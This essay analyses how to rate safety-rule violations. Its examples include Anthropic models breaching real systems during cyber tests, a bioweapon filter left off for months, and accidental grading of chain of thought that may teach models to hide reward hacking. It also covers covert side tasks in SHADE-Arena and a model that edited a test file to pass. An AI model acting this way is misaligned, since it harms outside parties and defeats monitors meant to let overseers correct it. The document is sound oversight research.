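The NRC handles some violations outside the colour system, including deliberate ones and those that impede its oversight, such as withholding a required report or supplying false information. It gives these a severity level and can impose fines. At Davis-Besse, it separately cited the operator for giving it incomplete and inaccurate information. The NRC relies on inspection records to estimate risk. A false record can make the estimate unreliable even though it doesn't make a pump more likely to break, so a low estimate can't excuse the violation.

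### How consistently people rate severity

A severity rating is useful only if different people would give roughly the same one. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several metrics inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% changed their severity ratings. The study used an earlier version of CVSS, so ratings under version 4.0 may be more or less consistent. Most participants knew about the system's problems but still considered it useful.

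Inconsistent ratings matter most near a threshold. If a company pauses an AI agent after a "high" finding but only schedules a fix after a "medium" one, the response may depend on who rated the finding, or when. Having two people rate each finding separately and compare their reasons would at least reveal disagreements.

People can also err consistently in one direction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month-long freeze on changes to the company's training tasks, during which it flagged problems in over 10% of them, such as ways for a model to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. A letter from the US congressman Greg Casar describes a similar failure at OpenAI. According to the letter, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its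 teams had noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but that nobody escalated it. In either case, a second rater from the same team might well have agreed with the first, so checking a random sample of dismissed findings would be a better way to detect this kind of error.

### How low findings combine

Attackers often exploit several flaws in sequence, which security teams call chaining. CISA gives an example with two flaws in one product. Flaw A lets an attacker run any code, but only from inside the target's network. Flaw B reveals sensitive information to anyone on the internet, and an attacker can use that information to get into the network. An analyst looking only at flaw A might rate it as less urgent because it requires network access, even though flaw B gives attackers a way to get that access.

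The same thing can happen with broken safety rules. Suppose that a reviewer at an AI company makes two discoveries:

- The automated monitor skips any change that an AI agent labels as documentation. The reviewer rates this low, because a second engineer reads every change.
- The release system automatically gives the second approval to any change labelled as documentation. The reviewer rates this low, because the monitor reads every change.

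Each rating relies on a safeguard that the other finding has removed, so an agent can send harmful code to users by mislabeling it. The reviewer can catch this by listing, beside each low rating, the safeguards it relies on, and reopening the rating whenever someone finds a fault in one of them.

Analysts using SSVC consider chaining when they decide whether an attacker could automate an attack. VEX justifications are less suited to chained attacks because each covers one known flaw, and CISA's guidance excludes chains involving future or unknown flaws. A company could therefore justify ignoring every flaw on a list, one at a time, and still be open to an attack that combined them with a flaw nobody had found yet.

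### Anthropic's models in real systems

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's systems. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A reviewer rating these incidents has to distinguish the harm that occurred (the outcome), the harm that the circumstances allowed (the exposure), and how readily each model takes harmful actions when it has the chance (its disposition).

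Anthropic (2026) investigated three of the incidents in depth. It replayed parts of them with altered evidence to see whether the models would behave differently. The outcomes and dispositions don't line up neatly:

| Model | Outcome | Evidence about disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database. | It usually carried on despite strong signs that its targets were real. |
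| An internal research model | It entered one outside system, then stopped when it realised that its target was real. | In replays from that moment, it backed away only about 5% of the time. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It downloaded a real company's user records and deleted a user's account. | It mostly held back when a notice said that access was not permitted. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It entered an outside system and read one person's personal information. | It had tried to abandon the task eight times. Anthropic has studied this incident less. |

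The internal research model stopped by itself, but the replays suggest that this was partly luck, so the outcome alone is more reassuring than it should be. Opus 4.7 did more damage, but it seems to have believed that it had permission, and a clear instruction not to touch the company's system stopped it in every replay.

Mythos 5 had the most worrying disposition. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence out of context, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Stronger signs that a target was real made it more likely to say so but didn't significantly change what it did. But one line stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

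#### How bad it could have been

All four models had internet access, which the tests were supposed to deny them. They ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Mythos 5 did limited harm partly because of who installed its package. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software in isolated environments to check it. The public repository removed the package in less than an hour. But ordinary programmers get software from the same repository, and any of them could have installed the package in that time, so the possible harm was greater than the harm that occurred.

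Anthropic also tested whether other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its newly built blocking monitors reliably detected the behaviour, and the safeguards it ships with one of its public models would have blocked all three. None of these safeguards was in use at the time, so they can't lower the rating for the tests. But the results suggest that the same behaviour would be less dangerous in ordinary use.

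Another monitor, which examines transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A reviewer therefore can't treat exposure and disposition as unrelated, since a model that explains away evidence of harm may also mislead the safeguard meant to detect that harm.

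#### Why the rating changed

In its first account, in July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and the company took these statements as sincere. After investigating further, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning.

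The change affects which repairs are enough. Isolating the test environment removes the exposure there, but a reckless model will still be reckless in its other work. Anthropic therefore built new simulated tests, including one with a task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

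These figures don't predict how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. In the real incidents, Anthropic also found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. Still, the newer models' results are high enough that a reviewer shouldn't consider the problem fixed just because the network is now closed.

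### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a different kind of violation, in which a safeguard failed with no known harm. Anthropic runs automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

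The failure combined three weaknesses. A setting meant only for internal use turned off the blocking, and it also turned off the logging, so nobody received a warning about suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without screening good enough to stop even relatively unskilled attackers. Blocking would have made the weak screening matter much less, and logging might have let Anthropic catch misuse afterwards.

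#### What "no evidence of misuse" shows

Finding no evidence of misuse is reassuring only if a search would probably have found it. Let p be the probability, before the search, that serious misuse happened, and d the probability that the search would find it if it had. If the search finds nothing, the probability that misuse happened anyway is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that p is 1 in 100, a figure chosen only for illustration:

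| Chance that the search would find misuse | Chance that misuse happened, if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 90% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | about 1 in 10,000 |

While the logging was off, the company was close to the top row. The lack of warnings showed almost nothing, because the system that should have recorded them wasn't working.

Anthropic then got much better evidence by searching the transcripts it had kept. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave so that the company can fix it. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a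 handful of conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this search. Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got a job red-teaming for one of its vendors, and their harmful requests would have looked like part of the job. The figures imply 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming outside Anthropic's own teams. If the staff drew their 30 from these, and 35 of the 378 were real misuse, the sample would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of missing them all. Reading all 378 would have removed that risk, although it might still have been hard to tell an attacker from a tester.

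The result also depends on how likely misuse was. A few contractors at Anthropic's vendors exploited a different flaw to use models outside their assigned work, so the company couldn't assume that everyone with access would follow the rules. Unnamed people also tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO's (2026) summary of a report that Anthropic published in September.

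Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument assumes that an attacker needs help over a long period. Mowshowitz disagrees, because an attacker stuck on a single step might need only one answer. If he is right, the length of the conversations is weaker evidence about the risk, and the conclusion depends more on how good the search was.

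#### Rating the loss of visibility

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, argues that a long gap in a critical safeguard that also stopped the safeguard's logging "is not a minor incident regardless of outcome". The NRC's separate treatment of violations that impede its oversight supports this view. Even if the added risk of a biological attack was tiny, the failure kept Anthropic from knowing that at the time. A reviewer could therefore rate the gap low for probable harm and high for loss of oversight.

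Anthropic similarly said the discovery made it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about. It also revised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" because that month's report had overlooked the contractor platforms. Mowshowitz agrees that the main concern is the likelihood of similar mistakes.

The same August report gives other reasons to ask how thorough the search was. rud.is notes that Anthropic's monitors sampled only 0.2% of some internal traffic, so a single harmful exchange there would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of being in the sample. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A finding of "no evidence of misuse" should therefore include the share of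 activity that was examined and how often the same search finds misuse planted by testers.

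## Testing the property directly after a rule is broken

A reviewer who finds a broken rule can sometimes measure the property itself instead of inferring it from the remaining safeguards. If a cook takes the chicken out of the oven early, someone can check the meat with a thermometer. A good reading shows that the chicken is safe only if the thermometer works and its tip is in the thickest part of the meat, which cooks last. Tests of AI models have similar limits.

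In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had accidentally broken the rule against grading a model's chain of thought. The rule protects monitorability, or how well a reader of the model's reasoning and actions can tell when it misbehaves. OpenAI then tested whether its models had become harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, assesses that evidence. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft of the disclosure.

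### How grading can spoil the reasoning

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned high scores. The grader may be a simple program that checks the answer or another language model that reads the transcript. Each attempt is called an episode.

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug and writes in its reasoning that it will edit the test so that the faulty code passes. A grader that sees only the final result may give this a high score. The agent then learns to cheat, but it has no reason to stop writing about it, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch it. A grader that also sees the reasoning may give a low score. The agent can then earn a higher one by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If it learns to hide the cheating, the monitor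 can no longer catch it.

Four things have to happen for a grading accident to do this kind of damage:

1. The grader receives the reasoning.
2. The reasoning changes the grader's scores.
3. The changed scores alter what the model writes in its reasoning.
4. The model stops writing something that a monitor needs.

A training log can show that the grader received the reasoning, which is enough to violate the rule. The other three steps need separate evidence.

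Research from 2025 shows that all four can happen. OpenAI had GPT-4o read a more capable model's reasoning on coding tasks and look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o was very effective, and much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. But Mowshowitz reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that when training put enough pressure on the reasoning, the models learned to hide their intent there and kept reward hacking. The research does not show how much accidental grading it takes to cause this.

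The reasoning was never a complete record. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning accurately described how they reached their answers. According to The Decoder, models that had learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring disclosed it in fewer than 2% of cases. GPT-4o's success came on a different kind of task. Cheating on a long coding task usually takes some planning, which tends to appear in the reasoning, whereas a model can pick a wrong answer that earns a reward without working anything out.

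To show that grading did damage, a reviewer therefore has to show that the reasoning leaves out more than it would have if nobody had graded it, not just that it leaves something out.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI found its violations by building a system that automatically detects when a grader can see a model's reasoning and running it on past training. Redwood Research reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected. OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

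Anthropic had disclosed a similar error in April. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the code calculating rewards had access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the document doesn't give the share of episodes affected for either model.

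Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised the estimates and added newer models. Mowshowitz quotes these figures from it:

| Model | Estimated share of episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Redwood Research gives 8% for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the August estimate for Opus 4.6 is about forty times lower. The figure for Mythos Preview also fell, possibly because the August estimates count only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Mowshowitz treats all the estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all the sources of exposure, and then found more.

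These shares are a poor measure of damage, because the effect depends on what does the scoring. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total will give the same score whether or not it receives the model's reasoning. A preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response, might well give a lower score if the reasoning admits to cheating. Anthropic says the exposed reasoning reached preference models in some cases, so it could have influenced the scores in at least part of the 8%.

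A developer can check whether the reasoning affects the score by taking a finished transcript, changing only the reasoning, and scoring it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning affected it.

### What OpenAI's tests could detect

OpenAI compared scores from graders that saw the reasoning with scores from graders that didn't. According to Redwood Research, the two sets of scores agreed about as often as scores from two graders that didn't see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. Seeing the reasoning therefore made no more difference than rewording the grader's prompt, which rules out a large effect on the scores.

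The comparison doesn't rule out that access to the reasoning had a small effect on scores. Redwood Research thinks two graders with reworded prompts might plausibly disagree on 3% of episodes. If so, the comparison couldn't rule out an effect on another 1%. Redwood Research would have liked OpenAI to report the average difference in reward with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards (a measure of how much they normally vary). That would show how much of the training signal depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

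OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score from its paper *Monitoring Monitorability* through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. Because this test examines the trained model, it can detect damage even if nobody knows how the grader caused it. But it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour and reasoning in its tasks. The score could also stay steady despite damage if another part of training made the model easier to monitor at the same time.

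A developer that repeats training without the violation can separate its effect from everything else that happens in training. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the model's monitorability score was unaffected. The rerun used the same score as the earlier test, though, so both would have missed any effect that the score doesn't measure. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the result for Instant may not apply to it.

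Finally, OpenAI described experiments in which it deliberately let training put pressure on the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, but the pressure didn't change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, which included how confident the model sounds in its reasoning. Other properties might change much sooner. A model that sounds confident in every episode may take a lot of training to change, while one that very occasionally mentions a forbidden goal might drop the habit quickly, or might take longer because the habit so rarely comes up during grading. Finding out would require an experiment on rare statements, which Redwood Research recommends that OpenAI run.

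### An effect that would escape all four tests

Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example of damage that is consistent with all of OpenAI's published evidence. In 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model writes that it has misaligned goals and wants power, and the grader lowers the model's score only in those episodes. During training, the model learns not to mention these goals, and its reasoning otherwise stays the same.

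The two kinds of grader would still agree almost all the time. The monitorability score and the properties OpenAI measured in its pressure experiments wouldn't change. But the developer would have lost its clearest warning that the model had dangerous goals.

The share of all episodes involved would be tiny:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 in 100,000

Redwood Research gives this product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right if the grader had penalised 1% of the affected episodes, a rate Redwood Research uses elsewhere in the review.

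The slip matters because the argument depends on scale. Redwood Research suggests that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The penalty would have affected up to 1.5 billion of them at the 1% rate, but only 150 million at 0.1%.

Redwood Research argues that OpenAI may have done so much training that even 1.5 parts in 10,000 of it exceeds the training in almost all the research on how quickly grading damages monitorability. The corrected figure reduces the amount of training in the 0.1% example to a tenth of what it was. The argument is unchanged for the 1% case, which OpenAI's comparison of graders also can't rule out.

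The comparison also assumes that the damage is proportional to the pressure. On that assumption, training on a million episodes in which the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth of the variation in reward should change the reasoning about as much as training on a hundred episodes in which it determines the whole reward. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against this, but says the teams that train frontier models probably know much more. Those teams also know how much training was involved, which OpenAI left out of its account because it is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research considers this the most important missing fact.

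#### How many transcripts a search would need

Reading transcripts is a more direct way to look for rare statements. If a statement appears in a share r of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the statement appears in 1 in 1,000 transcripts, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including an example, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a 95% chance would require about 30,000 transcripts. That is a lot for people to read but not for an automated monitor, provided the monitor can detect the statement.

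The sample has to come from early in the affected training, before the model could have learned to leave its goals out of its reasoning. Later transcripts, including those from the finished model, would contain no mention of goals whether the model had learned to omit them or had never had any.

Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's staff or monitors may already have examined enough episodes to notice if 1 in 1,000 mentioned alarming goals. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they considered the example unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

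#### How much concern was left

Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. To see what that means, suppose that a reviewer had put the chance of serious trouble from a model at 1%, and news of the accident raised it to 6%. Removing 80% of the five-point increase brings the estimate back to 2%. The model now looks much safer than it did when the news broke, but still somewhat riskier than before. (Redwood Research does not give figures of this kind for the risk itself.)

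It separately puts the chance that training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals, or of other worrying things, at about 3%, with a question mark. Both numbers are judgments that nobody could derive from the published tests. They are still more useful than a verdict that monitorability is "intact", because they allow for effects the tests could have missed.

### The rule protects more than one property

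As with the braking logic at Warsaw, the verdict depends on which property the reviewer asks about, because the rule against grading a model's reasoning has two purposes. It helps developers catch a model that is about to do something harmful and find out whether the model has harmful goals.

Redwood Research thinks the suppression in its example would do more damage to the second purpose. A model that no longer mentions a desire for power would probably still have to write out a plan before carrying out a complicated attack, so a monitor could catch the plan about as well as before. The control measures would mostly still work, but the developer would know less about the model's alignment, meaning whether it has the intended goals.

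Because of that loss, developers might later miss evidence that would have changed how they trained the next model. The model might also misbehave in small ways that require no written planning. And if the company trained future models on this one's outputs, those models might learn both its goals and its tendency not to mention them.

There is fairly good evidence that monitors can still catch harmful actions, since OpenAI's score includes tasks that test for misbehaviour, but weak evidence that the model would still reveal a rarely mentioned goal. A reviewer should therefore record these as two findings.

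### When some of the evidence is private

OpenAI's disclosure sometimes said that a possible problem was fine without showing why. Redwood Research describes three ways a reviewer can treat such gaps, which lead to different verdicts:

- **Assume the best.** The reviewer supposes that the missing information would support the developer's conclusion. OpenAI's account then looks very reasonable.
- **Ignore what the developer doesn't back up.** The reviewer relies only on the evidence provided. The account looks somewhat weaker, and Redwood Research's own assessment is closest to this approach.
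- **Assume the worst.** The reviewer asks whether the account would still be convincing if its writers had picked only the evidence that helped them. By that standard, Redwood Research finds it "absolutely not convincing".

The choice of standard matters more here than a small change in any test result, and it shouldn't depend on whether the reviewer likes the company. A reviewer can reasonably give a developer the benefit of the doubt about a weak model with several other safeguards, but should ask for more evidence when being wrong would be catastrophic and outsiders have no other way to check. Choosing the standard before reading the results makes it harder to relax the standard for a convenient result.

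Developers can also make the choice matter less by disclosing more. Redwood Research struggled to evaluate key claims in the first draft, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Anthropic gave an internal team access to the text it had removed from its April report, and promised the same access to some outside reviewers. It planned to ask both groups whether the removals were appropriate.

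An outside review doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers say Anthropic removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can test whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its report, but it can't show that the report is complete.

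### Mythos Preview's worse result

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview gave the company more reason for concern. One of them, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret, harmful side task, and measures how often it completes the side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, earlier models had almost never succeeded, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. This suggested that it was modestly better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

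Other tests looked for different problems:

| Test | Result for Mythos Preview | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-LinuxBench, another test with secret side tasks | Slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting | A model might recognise the test and hold back. |
| Keeping a password secret through a long conversation | It couldn't do so reliably, and did worse than Opus 4.6. | Keeping a secret on request may differ from hiding a goal of its own. |
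| Replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase | It solved the problems as well as before. | The reasoning could leave things out without hiding anything in its wording. |

The last test rules out the worry that the model was using its choice of words as a private code for its calculations, because a paraphrase would have destroyed the code and made its answers worse. But a paraphrase of a transcript that never mentions a goal won't mention the goal either. A reviewer would therefore learn almost nothing from this result about whether grading had suppressed anything, even though it seems like good news about the same property.

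In April Anthropic said it didn't know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed monitorability had suffered substantial damage, as the SHADE-Arena results indicated, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

The rise from almost zero to 3.8% doesn't by itself show that grading caused it. Mythos Preview is much more capable than the models before it, and a more capable model may be better at keeping secrets anyway. Opus 4.6 isn't a clean comparison either, because the same error affected its training. A rerun like OpenAI's, with the exposure removed, would help separate these explanations.

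Anyone deciding how far to trust a monitor that reads Mythos Preview's reasoning needs to know how often the model can evade it, regardless of what made the model better at evasion. Anthropic also needs to know the cause when it decides what to repair, because removing the exposure won't help much if the new ability comes from somewhere else.

How much the damage weakens Anthropic's safety case also depends on how the case uses the model's reasoning. Anthropic already considered monitoring a model's reasoning an unreliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It relied on the narrower claim that if a topic is missing from the reasoning, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it. A model may manage simple sabotage without such thinking, but complicated sabotage would be harder.

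That narrower claim still matters. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that the report acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Part of the evidence is that the models are bad at keeping things out of their reasoning, but grading that reasoning could teach them to do so.

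### How well the monitorability score works

OpenAI's conclusion depends heavily on its monitorability score, so errors in the score could affect the comparison across training stages and the rerun. Redwood Research read *Monitoring Monitorability* and had no major objections to its method. OpenAI has since released some of the tests, and later runs on DeepSeek models have exposed weaknesses.

#### Tests with hints

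Some tests add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model then chooses B much more often, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor should be able to tell this from the model's reasoning.

Suppose the model chooses B 30% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. At least half of the B answers it gives with the hint must be due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. The scoring method therefore gives the monitor the full score for detecting hints if it flags at least half of those B answers. If a weaker hint raised the share of B answers from 30% to 31%, the monitor could get the full score by flagging only 1 in 31 of them.

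To avoid such easy marks, the method discards questions on which the hint has too little effect, which often leaves few. With three of DeepSeek's smaller models, on average only 3% to 5% of 500 mathematics questions qualified, and 19% to 24% of 90 harder ones. Different questions also qualified for different models, so two models' scores can come from different sets of questions. The qualifying questions could also differ between two stages of one model's training, and a steady score might then hide a change. OpenAI's larger models may keep more of the questions, but a reviewer would want to know how many, and whether they were the same ones throughout.

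#### Tests with known steps

Other tests use problems with only a few possible solutions. If the model gets the right answer, it must have used one of them, so the monitor checks its reasoning for the steps of those solutions. If the model finds a solution that the test's designers didn't think of, the monitor will look for steps the model never took, and the model will seem less monitorable than it is.

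These tests show whether a model writes out its working. A model could do that faithfully on every problem and still never mention a harmful goal, so the tests would help little with Redwood Research's example.

#### Tests with impossible tasks

The tests closest to real misbehaviour give a model a programming task that it supposedly can't complete honestly, because the solution has to be impossibly short or fast. If the model passes anyway, it is presumed to have cheated, and the test checks whether the monitor detected it.

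Some of the tasks turned out to be possible. In one, the reference solution was 1,317 characters long and the test allowed only 96, but the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct solution in 93. A monitor that truthfully reported no cheating for that solution would have lost marks.

In another task, the limit was 20 characters. The same model decided that this must be a mistake, changed the limit in the test file to 2,000, and wrote an ordinary solution. Whether that counts as cheating is debatable, particularly in the version of the task that doesn't prohibit changing the tests.

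Cases like these could be common enough to distort the score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every check in 24 of 125 attempts at tasks with an "impossible" time limit and in 24 of 250 with an "impossible" length limit. Only some of those passes were honest, so someone has to read the transcripts before using them to grade a monitor.

None of this shows that OpenAI's models became less monitorable. Errors of this kind make the score noisier and can make a small change harder to detect. A reviewer can estimate the effect by training a model to hide a known behaviour at several rates, then finding the lowest rate at which the score reliably falls. Without this calibration, a reviewer who sees no change in the score doesn't know how large a change the test could have missed.

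### Damage without a violation

A model's reasoning can also become less informative when nobody has broken the rule. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes early experiments in which researchers trained language models on toy tasks and penalised certain content only in the final output. In one experiment, the penalty was for admitting to cheating on the task, and the models stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning too. The researchers suspect the same would happen in more realistic training, but toy tasks can't show how strong the effect would be.

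Models can also inherit habits from their predecessors. Companies sometimes train a new model on text from an older one, and if the older model had learned to leave things out, the new one may do the same. Anthropic says Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

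Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these two causes matter more than the small share of episodes that OpenAI accidentally graded. It therefore warns companies and outside campaigners against focusing too much on this one rule. A company could follow it perfectly and still produce a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor.

OpenAI's before-and-after comparison couldn't have detected an inherited habit, because the model would have had it before the affected stages began. The rerun couldn't have revealed the habit either if it started from the same inherited data. To find this kind of damage, a company has to test every new model's monitorability against a fixed standard, even if no one has reported a violation.

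## Why a harmless violation may still matter

Suppose a reviewer finds that a violation did no harm. Forty changes went out without a second review, but the monitor read them all in time, and a later inspection found nothing wrong with them. The company then has a simple argument for moving on:

1. The requirement's only value lies in securing the property.
2. The property stayed secure.
3. Therefore the violation doesn't matter.

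The argument that a harmless violation doesn't matter works for some rules. A cook with a reliable thermometer, for example, has no reason to regret ignoring the recipe's cooking time. But many safety rules have more than one purpose, and a good outcome doesn't show that the property was secure. Even if the rule had only one purpose and the property was secure, the violation may reveal a problem elsewhere in the company.

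### Whether a rule is worth more than its purpose

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended a view close to the first premise. He argued that moral rules, such as keeping promises, are only rules of thumb for getting good results. He imagined sailors whose almanac gives their correct position 99% of the time. A sailor who has worked out the position directly and is sure of the answer would be foolish to prefer the almanac when the two disagree. Smart thought it equally foolish to keep a moral rule when breaking it would clearly do more good, and called doing so "superstitious rule-worship".

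But Smart accepts that a sailor who is likely to miscalculate should stick to the almanac, and that people should distrust their own reasoning when they have an interest in the answer. His example is an unhappily married man considering divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children. An engineer who wants to release a change before the weekend has a similar interest in the answer. Smart's view would therefore excuse an engineer who had good evidence that the change was harmless and had allowed for bias, but not one who merely felt confident.

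*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) separates justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. A legislator can ask whether punishing thieves benefits society, but a judge has to ask whether this defendant broke the law. A batter can argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but can't ask for a fourth strike today on the grounds that it would be best on the whole. Promising works the same way. People make promises so that others can plan around them, which would be impossible if people who made promises remained free to do whatever seemed best at the time.

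Rawls also suggests testing an excuse by describing the institution that would result from allowing it. He imagines one where officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think this would benefit society. Framing one person might look useful, but under this institution nobody would know whether a convict was guilty, and little would restrain the officials. A company that wants to excuse the forty changes should likewise imagine a policy that lets engineers skip the second review whenever they think a change is harmless. Under that policy, overconfident engineers would get the least review even though they need it most.

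This argument doesn't cover every rule. Rawls accepts that some are rules of thumb, and that a practice can allow exceptions when following it would have extremely severe consequences. Smart would add that even a rule such as driving on the left gives no reason for action by itself, and only helps drivers predict what others will do. On his view, a reviewer should find out who was relying on the broken rule. If another team had set its monitor to ignore small changes because two engineers were supposed to read them, the missed reviews also affected that team's safeguard.

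The legal scholar Frederick Schauer starts from the fact that rules are generalisations, so they give the wrong result in some cases. A minimum driving age of sixteen excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) argues that if officials may set a rule aside whenever its purpose supports a different decision, it isn't a rule for them. By this reasoning, if engineers may skip the second review of any change they consider harmless, the company has no rule about second reviews, only an instruction not to release harmful changes.

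Following a rule rigidly produces some silly results, but one reason Schauer gives for doing it anyway is that people who are free to depart from the rule will sometimes misjudge which results are silly. Suppose engineers consider 1,000 changes too simple to need a second review, and they are wrong about two. If each review takes half an hour and would catch any harmful change, a rule requiring a second review of every change would add about 500 hours of unnecessary work and stop two harmful changes. That is worthwhile if a harmful change could delete customers' files, but not if it could only misalign a button. Schauer agrees that following the rule strictly won't always be worthwhile.

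Schauer also describes a compromise, in which people follow a rule unless a quick look reveals a very strong reason not to. The philosopher Gerald Postema objects that this is no different from weighing the value of having the rule in each case. Schauer replies that under his compromise a reason can outweigh the rule, but a person can't decide that the rule has no weight. An engineer who releases an urgent fix with one approval because a fault is deleting customers' files has a reason that might outweigh the rule. Believing that the rule was pointless for this change is not such a reason, even if the change turns out to be harmless.

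The person who breaks a rule may also lack the authority to make exceptions. Schauer gives the example of a police officer who wants to record a suspect's conversations without the court order the law requires. The officer may be right that the recording would do more good than harm, but many people would still not want police officers to make that decision. A company can let engineers ask for exceptions while giving someone else the power to grant them.

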